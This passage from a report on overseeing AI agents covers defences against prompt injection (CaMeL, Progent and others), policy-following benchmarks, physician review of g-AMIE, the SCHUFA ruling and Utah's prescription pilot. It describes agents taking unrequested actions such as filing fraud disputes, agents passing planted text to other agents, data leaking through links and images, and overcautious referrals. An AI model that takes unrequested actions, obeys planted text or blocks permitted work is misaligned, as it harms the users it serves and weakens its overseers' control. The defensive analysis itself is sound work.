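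Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore assume that some injections will reach the model. They describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Design | How it works | What planted or misleading text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Lead to the wrong choice from the list, if it is in the user's message. |
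| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Falsify the answer about its own document. |
| Dual model | A planning model uses tools but never reads outside text. A second model reads it but has no tools. | Falsify a value that the second model returns. |
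| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the second model. | Falsify a value that the program uses. |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply. | Influence the step before the removal, such as a search. |

Each design makes the agent less flexible. For example, an agent that never sees the results of a database query cannot try another query when the results don't answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this loss of flexibility for ten applications but do not measure it.

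### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the code-writing design with a record of where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's rules.

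Suppose a claimant uploads a decision letter and asks for an appointment before the appeal deadline. The privileged model writes three steps: get the deadline from the letter, find a free slot before it, and book that slot. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns a date. Text planted in the letter could make that date wrong, so the appointment might come too late, but it cannot add a fourth step that emails the claim to somebody. If the claimant had also asked the agent to send an email, the tags could stop it from sending her private data to an address taken from the letter.

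Agents complete fewer tasks under this protection, partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees what any tool returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured this effect on a benchmark in which several agents share multi-step professional tasks. They set no rules on data, so CaMeL only fixed the plan. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

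They also found that when each agent is protected separately, one agent can still paste untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as trusted. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

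These averages overstate how much CaMeL helped the newest models in the test. Without any protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. But the attacks in the benchmark are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested. An operator has to decide whether that remaining risk justifies using CaMeL and losing about one task in eight.

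Rules on data reduce task completion more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of them with the rules off and 38% with the rules on. The rules made some ordinary tasks impossible. To pay a bill, for instance, the agent must send money based on a document's contents, which a strict rule forbids.

Their own agent, RANDORI, lets the planning model state in advance which untrusted values the program may use for such actions. With its checks always on, RANDORI completed 75% of the tasks using GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request. Tracking where data came from cannot show whether a bill is genuine. The test had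 only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates are rough.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL began to treat the value as trusted. They wrote RANDORI in a new language and used computer-checked proofs to rule out such errors. A limit enforced by software can fail if the software has errors, but an operator can find and fix those more easily than a model's tendency to misread its instructions.

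### Progent

Progent checks an agent's tool calls before they run, without changing the agent's design. Its rules resemble the benefits adviser's. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, and rules that forbid a tool take priority over rules that allow it. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A general-purpose assistant does too many different jobs for one fixed set of rules, so Progent has a language model write rules for each task from the user's request. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent applies a change automatically if a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, confirms that the new rules permit no call the old ones blocked. Any other change needs approval, which was the case for only 6% of changes on AgentDojo.

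For an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, every request for more access was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

Progent therefore appears to reduce task completion far less than CaMeL does, but the tests used different models and attacks. It also offers a weaker guarantee, because an agent under Progent still reads untrusted text and can misuse any tool that its current rules allow. Simple rules may do so well on this benchmark because many of the attacks need an action that the user's task would never involve. Garby and colleagues found this in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of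 Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

SecureClaw, which protects data as well as actions, reduced task completion by an amount between the two. With GPT-4o mini, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo without attacks fell from 70% to 61%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31% to 0.6%.

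*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of the 41 defences it reviewed required extra computation, often from another language model. Most advisers can avoid much of this computation. The benefits office knows in advance what its agent is for, so it can write the rules once. Checking a tool call against them then takes almost no time.

### How well agents follow service policies

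Software can easily enforce a $200 cap, but operators often rely on the model to apply service policies that depend on what the customer says and how several rules interact. Tests in the τ-bench family measure how well this works. The agent receives a written policy and tools connected to a simulated database, and talks to a customer played by another language model. It succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct result and the agent's replies contain the required information, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains.

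Scores on the older tests have risen. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail*, the best model from 2024 and early 2025 completed 72% of tasks. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% in retail, airline and telecom tasks, according to *τ-knowledge* from Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark and also deploys customer service agents. Another test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), gave similar results on 555 tasks with business software. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 84% and Claude Opus 5 completed 83%. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 81% at about a fortieth of Opus 5's cost, so a more expensive model may not help much.

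Agents do much worse when they have to find the policy themselves. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents. An average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Finding the policy was only part of the difficulty, since no model exceeded 40% even when the researchers supplied the right documents.

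In a later update, Sierra reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of these tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Newer models may do better. If all the tasks were equally hard for GPT-5.5, it would succeed four times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must complete some tasks reliably and fail others almost every time. An operator that identifies the reliable tasks can give the agent tools only for those.

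A single score also mixes two kinds of failure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that each task in τ²-bench, the second version, requires the agent either to refuse or to act correctly. A bank would want separate figures for the two. Sierra's review of transcripts also found that many models did what the customer wanted and then added something unrequested, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. A list of permitted tools would not prevent this if both tools were on it, and only a confirmation for each change would stop the extra one.

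Voice agents are weaker still. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents with step-by-step reasoning completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. The most common obstacle was authentication, because an agent that misheard a name or email address could not continue. An operator could avoid this by having callers sign in through an app or keypad, which would also mean that the model doesn't decide who the caller is.

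*Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people. An operator should therefore not assume that an agent that scores 80% in tests with simulated customers will handle 80% of real cases correctly.

### Output channels

The operator can also restrict who receives the agent's messages and what they contain. The safest source for an address is the user's record, because an address in the conversation or in a document may come from an attacker. In one of Progent's examples, the agent looks up its user's name on a messaging service, and the rules then block messages to anyone else. If the benefits office let its agent send appointment reminders, the office could allow them to go only to the claimant's registered address. It would need a separate rule for transferring a caller to a phone line.

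Fixed forms limit what an agent can put in a message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor. If every field in the summary has set choices, the summary can't pass on planted instructions, but it also leaves out any symptom that fits none of the choices. A single free-text box can remove much of this protection, since an agent could put a customer's private details in the comments field of a hotel booking.

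When an agent can send only approved messages, staff write the wording, the model chooses which message to send, and the software fills in details such as the date. In a similar design for a chatbot about medicines, the model finds relevant passages in the official leaflet, and users see only those passages. Every word then comes from the leaflet, but the model can still leave out a warning.

The agent's reply to the user needs limits too. A link can carry private data to another website if the user clicks it, and an image can do so without a click, because the browser contacts the image's address automatically. The operator can remove images from replies and allow links only to its own pages.

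Agents that work together also send each other data, and a check on the final reply does not cover these messages. In Ma and Schmid's test of attacks on private data, unprotected agents leaked data through messages to each other in 93% of cases. SecureClaw reduced this to 0.2% by giving the agents a reference number and a short summary in place of the data. An agent can then ask the executor to send an invoice to an approver without reading the full invoice.

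### Advice that needs no tool

These permission checks do not apply when an agent tells the user something harmful. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover text replies or attacks that use only permitted actions, such as persuading an agent to favour one product among several valid options.

Suppose the benefits adviser reads the woman's claim, which it is permitted to do, and wrongly tells her that she need not report her reduced hours until her next annual review. She could go months without money she is entitled to, while the software would record one permitted call and no blocked ones.

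An agent that lacks a tool can also talk a user through doing the task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) includes telecom tasks in which both the agent and the customer have tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. An agent can also do this when the operator does not want it to. For example, an agent with no tool for closing a claim can still advise a claimant to close it herself and explain how. Restricting the agent to approved messages would prevent this, but would make it as inflexible as the Los Angeles chatbots.

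## Gathering the facts and leaving the advice to a professional

An operator can also control advice by having the agent ask the questions and draft an answer, while a professional decides what the user receives. Google built its history-taking system, g-AMIE, to test this arrangement. It is a restricted version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which discusses diagnoses with patients directly. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and a trial with actors. The researchers modelled the design on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients fairly independently while the physician remains accountable.

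### What counts as individualized medical advice

During the interview, g-AMIE must not give individualized medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as either of two things:

- **A diagnosis** that is specific to the patient's situation and rests on an interpretation of their symptoms, medical history or test results.
- **A recommendation for management**, such as a treatment, medication, lifestyle change, test or referral, that is fitted to the patient's needs and health goals.

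The agent may therefore ask whatever it needs to and give general information, which the definition of advice doesn't cover. It could explain what a blood test measures, but not tell the patient to have one.

Some replies are hard to classify as advice or not. In one acted consultation, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. That could be a request for information or a recommendation to monitor blood pressure. In another, a patient did not understand a pathology report that found a "complete mole" after a miscarriage. A nurse practitioner explained the condition and its association with cancer, and added that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone level. The raters did not count either reply as definite advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80%.

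An agent can also reveal a diagnosis through its questions. A patient asked whether chest pain spreads to the left arm may guess the suspected diagnosis. The definition does not cover this, and a rule that did would make it difficult to take a medical history.

### From the interview to an approved message

The interview has three phases, each with its own system prompt. In the first phase, the agent takes a broad history, covering the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's background. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it has learned, which helps it decide whether to keep asking. It moves on once it can draw up a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

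In the second phase, the agent revises that list at every turn and asks questions to help choose between the candidates. In the third, it summarises the history for the patient, asks for corrections and invites questions. It then explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

By the end of the conversation, the agent has formed a diagnosis that it must keep from the patient. Vedadi and colleagues did not rely on instructions alone, because a model trained to be helpful might give in to a worried patient, who may ask for the diagnosis. They added a guard model that checks every reply before the patient sees it. Its prompt contains the definition of advice and many examples, and the researchers refined it on conversations that medical students had labelled. If the guard finds advice, it revises the reply, up to three times per turn. The cap limits the patient's wait, but a reply could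 presumably still contain advice after the third revision.

After the interview, the software writes a case note in SOAP, a format that physicians already use. The note has four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (the next steps). The model writes them in that order, so it summarises the facts before it draws conclusions. It then drafts a message that tells the patient the diagnosis and what to do next.

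A physician reviews the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen called the "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The physician can edit any section of the note and the message, then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The ban on advice during the interview depends on the judgement of two models, but the hold on the final message is enforced, because the patient receives no diagnosis until a physician approves the message.

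The physician does not have to be available during the interview. Some other medical chatbots need closer supervision. With Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. Doctors catch a bad reply sooner this way, but the service can handle only as many conversations as they can follow.

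### A trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, half of which involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. Actors played each patient three times in text chats: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had conducted each interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

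| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

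The 90.0% and 91.7% figures differ by a single interview, and only one rater judged each interview for advice, so the ranking of those two groups means little. The physicians' lower figure is more informative. Raters found that physicians definitely gave advice in 15% of cases, compared with 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and none for g-AMIE. One physician told a patient that she would have blood tests, which the reviewer had not yet approved.

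A language model scored the diagnoses against the known answers. g-AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of cases. Its plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps the case writers specified, but both groups of clinicians covered less than 35%.

Physicians took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than to conduct a full consultation by text. But the consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, and physicians usually talk to patients instead of typing, so the saving over an ordinary appointment is unknown. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

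Vedadi and colleagues warn against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. Medical schools teach physicians to form a diagnosis while they take a history, but nobody had trained these physicians to do this by text while withholding the diagnosis. The cases had known answers, and actors are not an exact substitute for patients. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times.

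### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 then saw a clinician. *The Lancet* has since published the study (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

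This version was less restricted than g-AMIE. It told patients their possible diagnoses and, if they asked, possible next steps, and presented both as matters to discuss with their clinician. The study is therefore evidence that AMIE can take histories from real patients, but it does not test whether an agent can withhold a diagnosis from them.

Physicians watched every conversation live and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. Supervisors spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) instead reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its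 first choice was right in 56%.

The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but one pregnancy-related case and one mental health case got through because the reason recorded for the appointment was not what the patient wanted to discuss. An operator that screens users by the reason they gave when booking should expect some out-of-scope cases to get through too, so the agent also has to recognise them during the conversation.

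The clinicians were supposed to read the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they had not had the chance, partly because staff had to email the documents separately from the clinic's record system. These patients still had a full appointment, so this probably did no harm. In g-AMIE's design, an unread case would wait, but pressing the approval button doesn't prove that the physician has read the case.

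*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it before seeing a specialist. PreA takes a history, makes preliminary diagnoses and writes a referral report. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher. This is good evidence that such reports save time, but weaker evidence about oversight, since a specialist can finish sooner either by not repeating questions or by not checking the answers.

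A randomised comparison with ordinary care would help more. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced one with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. In August, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the study as still under way.

### What the physicians' edits changed

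In the trial with actors, the panel rated each diagnosis before and after the reviewing physician edited the note. Edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in 4 of 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. The same reviewers improved 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses and 10 of the other clinicians'.

Part of the explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A simple calculation shows how good drafts can make review counterproductive. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of sound drafts that the reviewer spoils. The share of final answers with an error is then

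e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more drafts than they spoil. A reviewer who corrects half of all errors and spoils 5% of sound drafts lowers an error rate of 20% to 14%. If a better agent gets only 5% of drafts wrong, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 7%. This calculation counts all errors equally, but some are more serious than others. A reviewer who catches one missed heart attack may be worth having even if they make several notes slightly worse.

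The ratings may also not reflect everything the reviewers contributed. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the reviewers were consistently able to correct invented statements. They also often added warnings or advised more urgent care, though many other edits only shortened the text. Some reviewers wrote with billing or the patient's later doctors in mind, while the panel may have judged the notes for another purpose. The reviewers also had no training in the task and complained in interviews that they could not contact the patient directly.

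But the panel also judged that the reviewers had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, even though their instructions were to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Edits to the plan tended to make the recommended tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better. An operator that found the same pattern could ask its reviewers to concentrate on follow-up and to give a reason when they change a test.

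### When reviewers follow wrong advice

Reviewers can also fail by leaving a mistake uncorrected. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military that attributes this bias to limited attention. People devote less of their attention to checking a system that they expect to be right. The c in the formula may therefore fall as the agent improves.

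In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study then looked at the cases where the physician and the model had disagreed, and at whether the physician thought that a source cited by the model supported its answer.

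| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

When a source seemed to support the model's answer, physicians gave up a correct answer about two times in three. Citations help the public check an answer, but in this study they were associated with a sharp drop in experts' resistance to bad advice. However, the study did not assign the sources at random, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Some may have judged a source generously because the model had already persuaded them.

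Randomised trials have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several, including one by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed written cases, some of which came with recommendations from a deliberately biased AI system. The biased recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the system's reasoning did not remove the effect.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI assistance, in random order. Of 5,264 observations, only 12 (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction. But the AI displayed a wrong prediction only 120 times. If all 12 harms came from those 120, the pathologists were misled in one in ten of the cases where they needed to disagree with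 the AI. That is far better than the physicians did with supporting sources, but the overall rate was low more because the AI was usually right than because the pathologists caught its errors.

Adding a physician has not reliably improved on the AI alone, either. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the collaboration did not prove better than the AI alone. Asking professionals to decide before they see the draft is a sensible precaution because it shows what they would have done unaided, but this trial gives little reason to expect it to solve the problem.

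The other obvious remedies have weak support. Showing reviewers how confident the model is may not help them see where to look harder, because in the Boston study AMIE grew more confident as its conversations went on, and its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving physicians the model's written reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. Telling reviewers where the system tends to fail looks more promising, since it helped people catch errors in the experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe. A notice for g-AMIE's reviewers might warn that its summaries can omit symptoms. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely than it should have.

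### When a score is itself the decision

European courts have had to decide whether a decision counts as human just because a person takes the final step. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete what she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

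Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender made the only decision, SCHUFA's score was just preparation and Article 22 did not apply to it. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this was correct. The case was the first in which the Court interpreted the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

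In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU disagreed with SCHUFA. It reasoned that the law uses "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and that nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was low. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

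The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Boardman and Lölfing note in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the agency that produces the score must therefore comply with Article 22.

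Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then it requires safeguards, which for decisions based on a contract or consent include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the outcome. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which many triage agents use.

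An operator in the EU therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by calling an agent's output a recommendation. Suppose a benefits office's agent labels some claims "likely ineligible", and caseworkers reject nearly all of those claims. The label could count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs each letter. If an outside company runs the agent, that company may have to comply too.

The judgment does not set a percentage above which reliance becomes too strong, or discuss a reviewer who reads the whole file. Physicians approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but they had the transcript, edited many drafts and could ask for a follow-up. A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them. The agreement rates between physicians and the agent in Utah's prescription pilot are ambiguous in the same way. An operator needs to know what reviewers do when the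 draft is wrong to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does review only move the responsibility?

The first reason for review is accountability. A physician who approves a diagnosis can lose their licence over it, can explain the decision and can call the patient in. Some laws, such as the Illinois therapy law, and some contracts also require a professional. Review before release also gives the operator a chance to stop an error before it reaches anyone, which an audit of old conversations cannot do.

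The opposing argument is that review can leave the agent in charge while a professional takes the blame. The operator chooses the model, designs the screen and decides how many cases each reviewer must review per hour. The agent chooses which questions to ask, and g-AMIE covered only 64% of the listed warning symptoms. A physician who approves its draft is responsible for a decision that other people and software have largely shaped. Having the physician read an interview instead of conducting one saves time but makes this problem worse, and the operator saves less time when the physician checks more carefully.

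Supporters can reply that professionals have always relied on other people's work. A senior physician, for example, does not repeat every examination by a junior colleague. In the trial with actors, g-AMIE with a reviewer also scored higher than either group of clinicians with a reviewer, so patients might be better off even if the reviewer added little. The reviewers were new to the task, so the trial may understate what trained reviewers could do.

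But a senior physician usually knows the junior colleague's habits and can ask what the patient looked like, while g-AMIE's reviewers could do neither. The comparison with clinicians also supports the quality of the agent's drafts more than the value of the review, because the trial had no group in which g-AMIE's messages went out unreviewed. If the good results come from the drafts, an operator should not count the reviewer as a second safeguard until it has measured how many errors the reviewer catches.

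Review is still worthwhile where the law requires a professional or a mistake could kill someone. A reviewer who rarely intervenes may prevent the worst outcomes, and someone has to be answerable for them. The operator has to give the reviewer a real chance to disagree. It can set aside enough time for each case, let the reviewer contact the user, and occasionally insert a draft with a known error to see whether the reviewer notices, as long as that draft cannot reach a patient.

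The reviewer also needs the original material. If the agent's summary of a benefits claim omits a letter about the claimant's disability, even a careful caseworker who sees only the summary will approve the wrong result. For this reason, g-AMIE's screen shows the full transcript beside the note, although a physician short of time may read only the note.

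## Delegating one narrow decision in stages

A physician has to approve every diagnosis that g-AMIE sends to a patient. Utah is testing a way to phase out that kind of approval for one type of decision, whether to renew a prescription. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to ask Doctronic's AI agent for a renewal, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. If the agent does well, physicians will check its renewals only afterwards, and eventually only a sample of them.

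Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules so that a company can test a product under supervision, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Patients keep all their rights to sue, and the Office can end the agreement at any time.

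### What the agent may decide

Schedule B of the agreement contains Doctronic's proposal and safety protocol. It allows the agent to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment. The agent may renew only the 192 drugs listed in Schedule C, and may not renew controlled substances. Patients can have a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or remotely.

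Suppose a man has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list. He creates an account, and an outside company verifies his identity. He uploads a photograph of his pill bottle, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his. It then queries Surescripts, a national network that holds records of filled prescriptions, for anything more recent. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the agent refers him to a physician. Otherwise it asks what he takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether he has had side effects, allergies, recent illnesses or the usual laboratory tests. It also checks for interactions with his other medicines. Then it either recommends the renewal or refers the case.

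Part 3B of the schedule covers referrals. The agent must refer a case when it is too complex, when the information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Software can enforce the drug list, but referrals depend partly on the model's judgement of which cases are complex and on the patient's honesty and memory. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside team found potential weaknesses when users tried to misuse the system. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that "hard stops" prevented the agent from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.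 That conclusion does not establish what a determined user could obtain, but the drug list makes the worst outcomes less likely.

### Three phases of review

Part 3C of Schedule B sets out how physicians' review changes as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | If the agent wrongly renews a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | The physician can stop the renewal. |
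| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The patient may already be taking the drug. |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Most likely, no physician sees the error. |

In phase three, physicians also analyse referred cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year. A separate language model is meant to review all the agent's conversations with patients.

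Published accounts of these phases conflict. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a similar count and says physicians sample about 10% immediately afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. Under the signed agreement, the count is 250 patients across all drugs, and physicians must review every decision for the next 1,000 patients before any sampling begins.

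Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes, so checking 250 renewals in each class would mean checking 2,250 in advance. The agreement instead sets a total of 250 patients for all 192 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug. Some patients renew several drugs, but common drugs will make up most of the cases, so a rare one could reach phase two without a physician ever having checked a renewal of it. An operator could avoid this by moving each class forward separately, so that blood pressure drugs might reach phase two while blood thinners stayed in phase one.

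The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but not what results it must achieve. State officials have since written that the company must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. Reaching 250 patients is therefore not enough, but outsiders cannot tell from the agreement what results would count as consistent safety. The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. If a physician reviews a renewal a month later, the patient may have already finished a 30-day supply, whereas a review the next morning lets the physician phone the patient before much harm is done.

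### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with the agent on 97% of the recommendations.

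The agent referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. Physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. For every 100 cases, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
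| Refer | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Refer | Physician found it overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is a better measure of agreement than the 97% that Doctronic has publicly cited. The higher figure counts a recommendation as correct if either of two physicians accepted it, a rule that can raise the score but not lower it. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so nobody gave a second opinion on the 66 that the first had accepted, some of which might also have drawn objections.

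The table also implies that first reviewers wanted more information in about 26 of every 100 cases. The agent referred 19 of these and recommended renewal in the other six or seven, so it missed about a quarter of them. A reviewer could, however, want another test without thinking the renewal dangerous. In an earlier update, the Office reported that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements with a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

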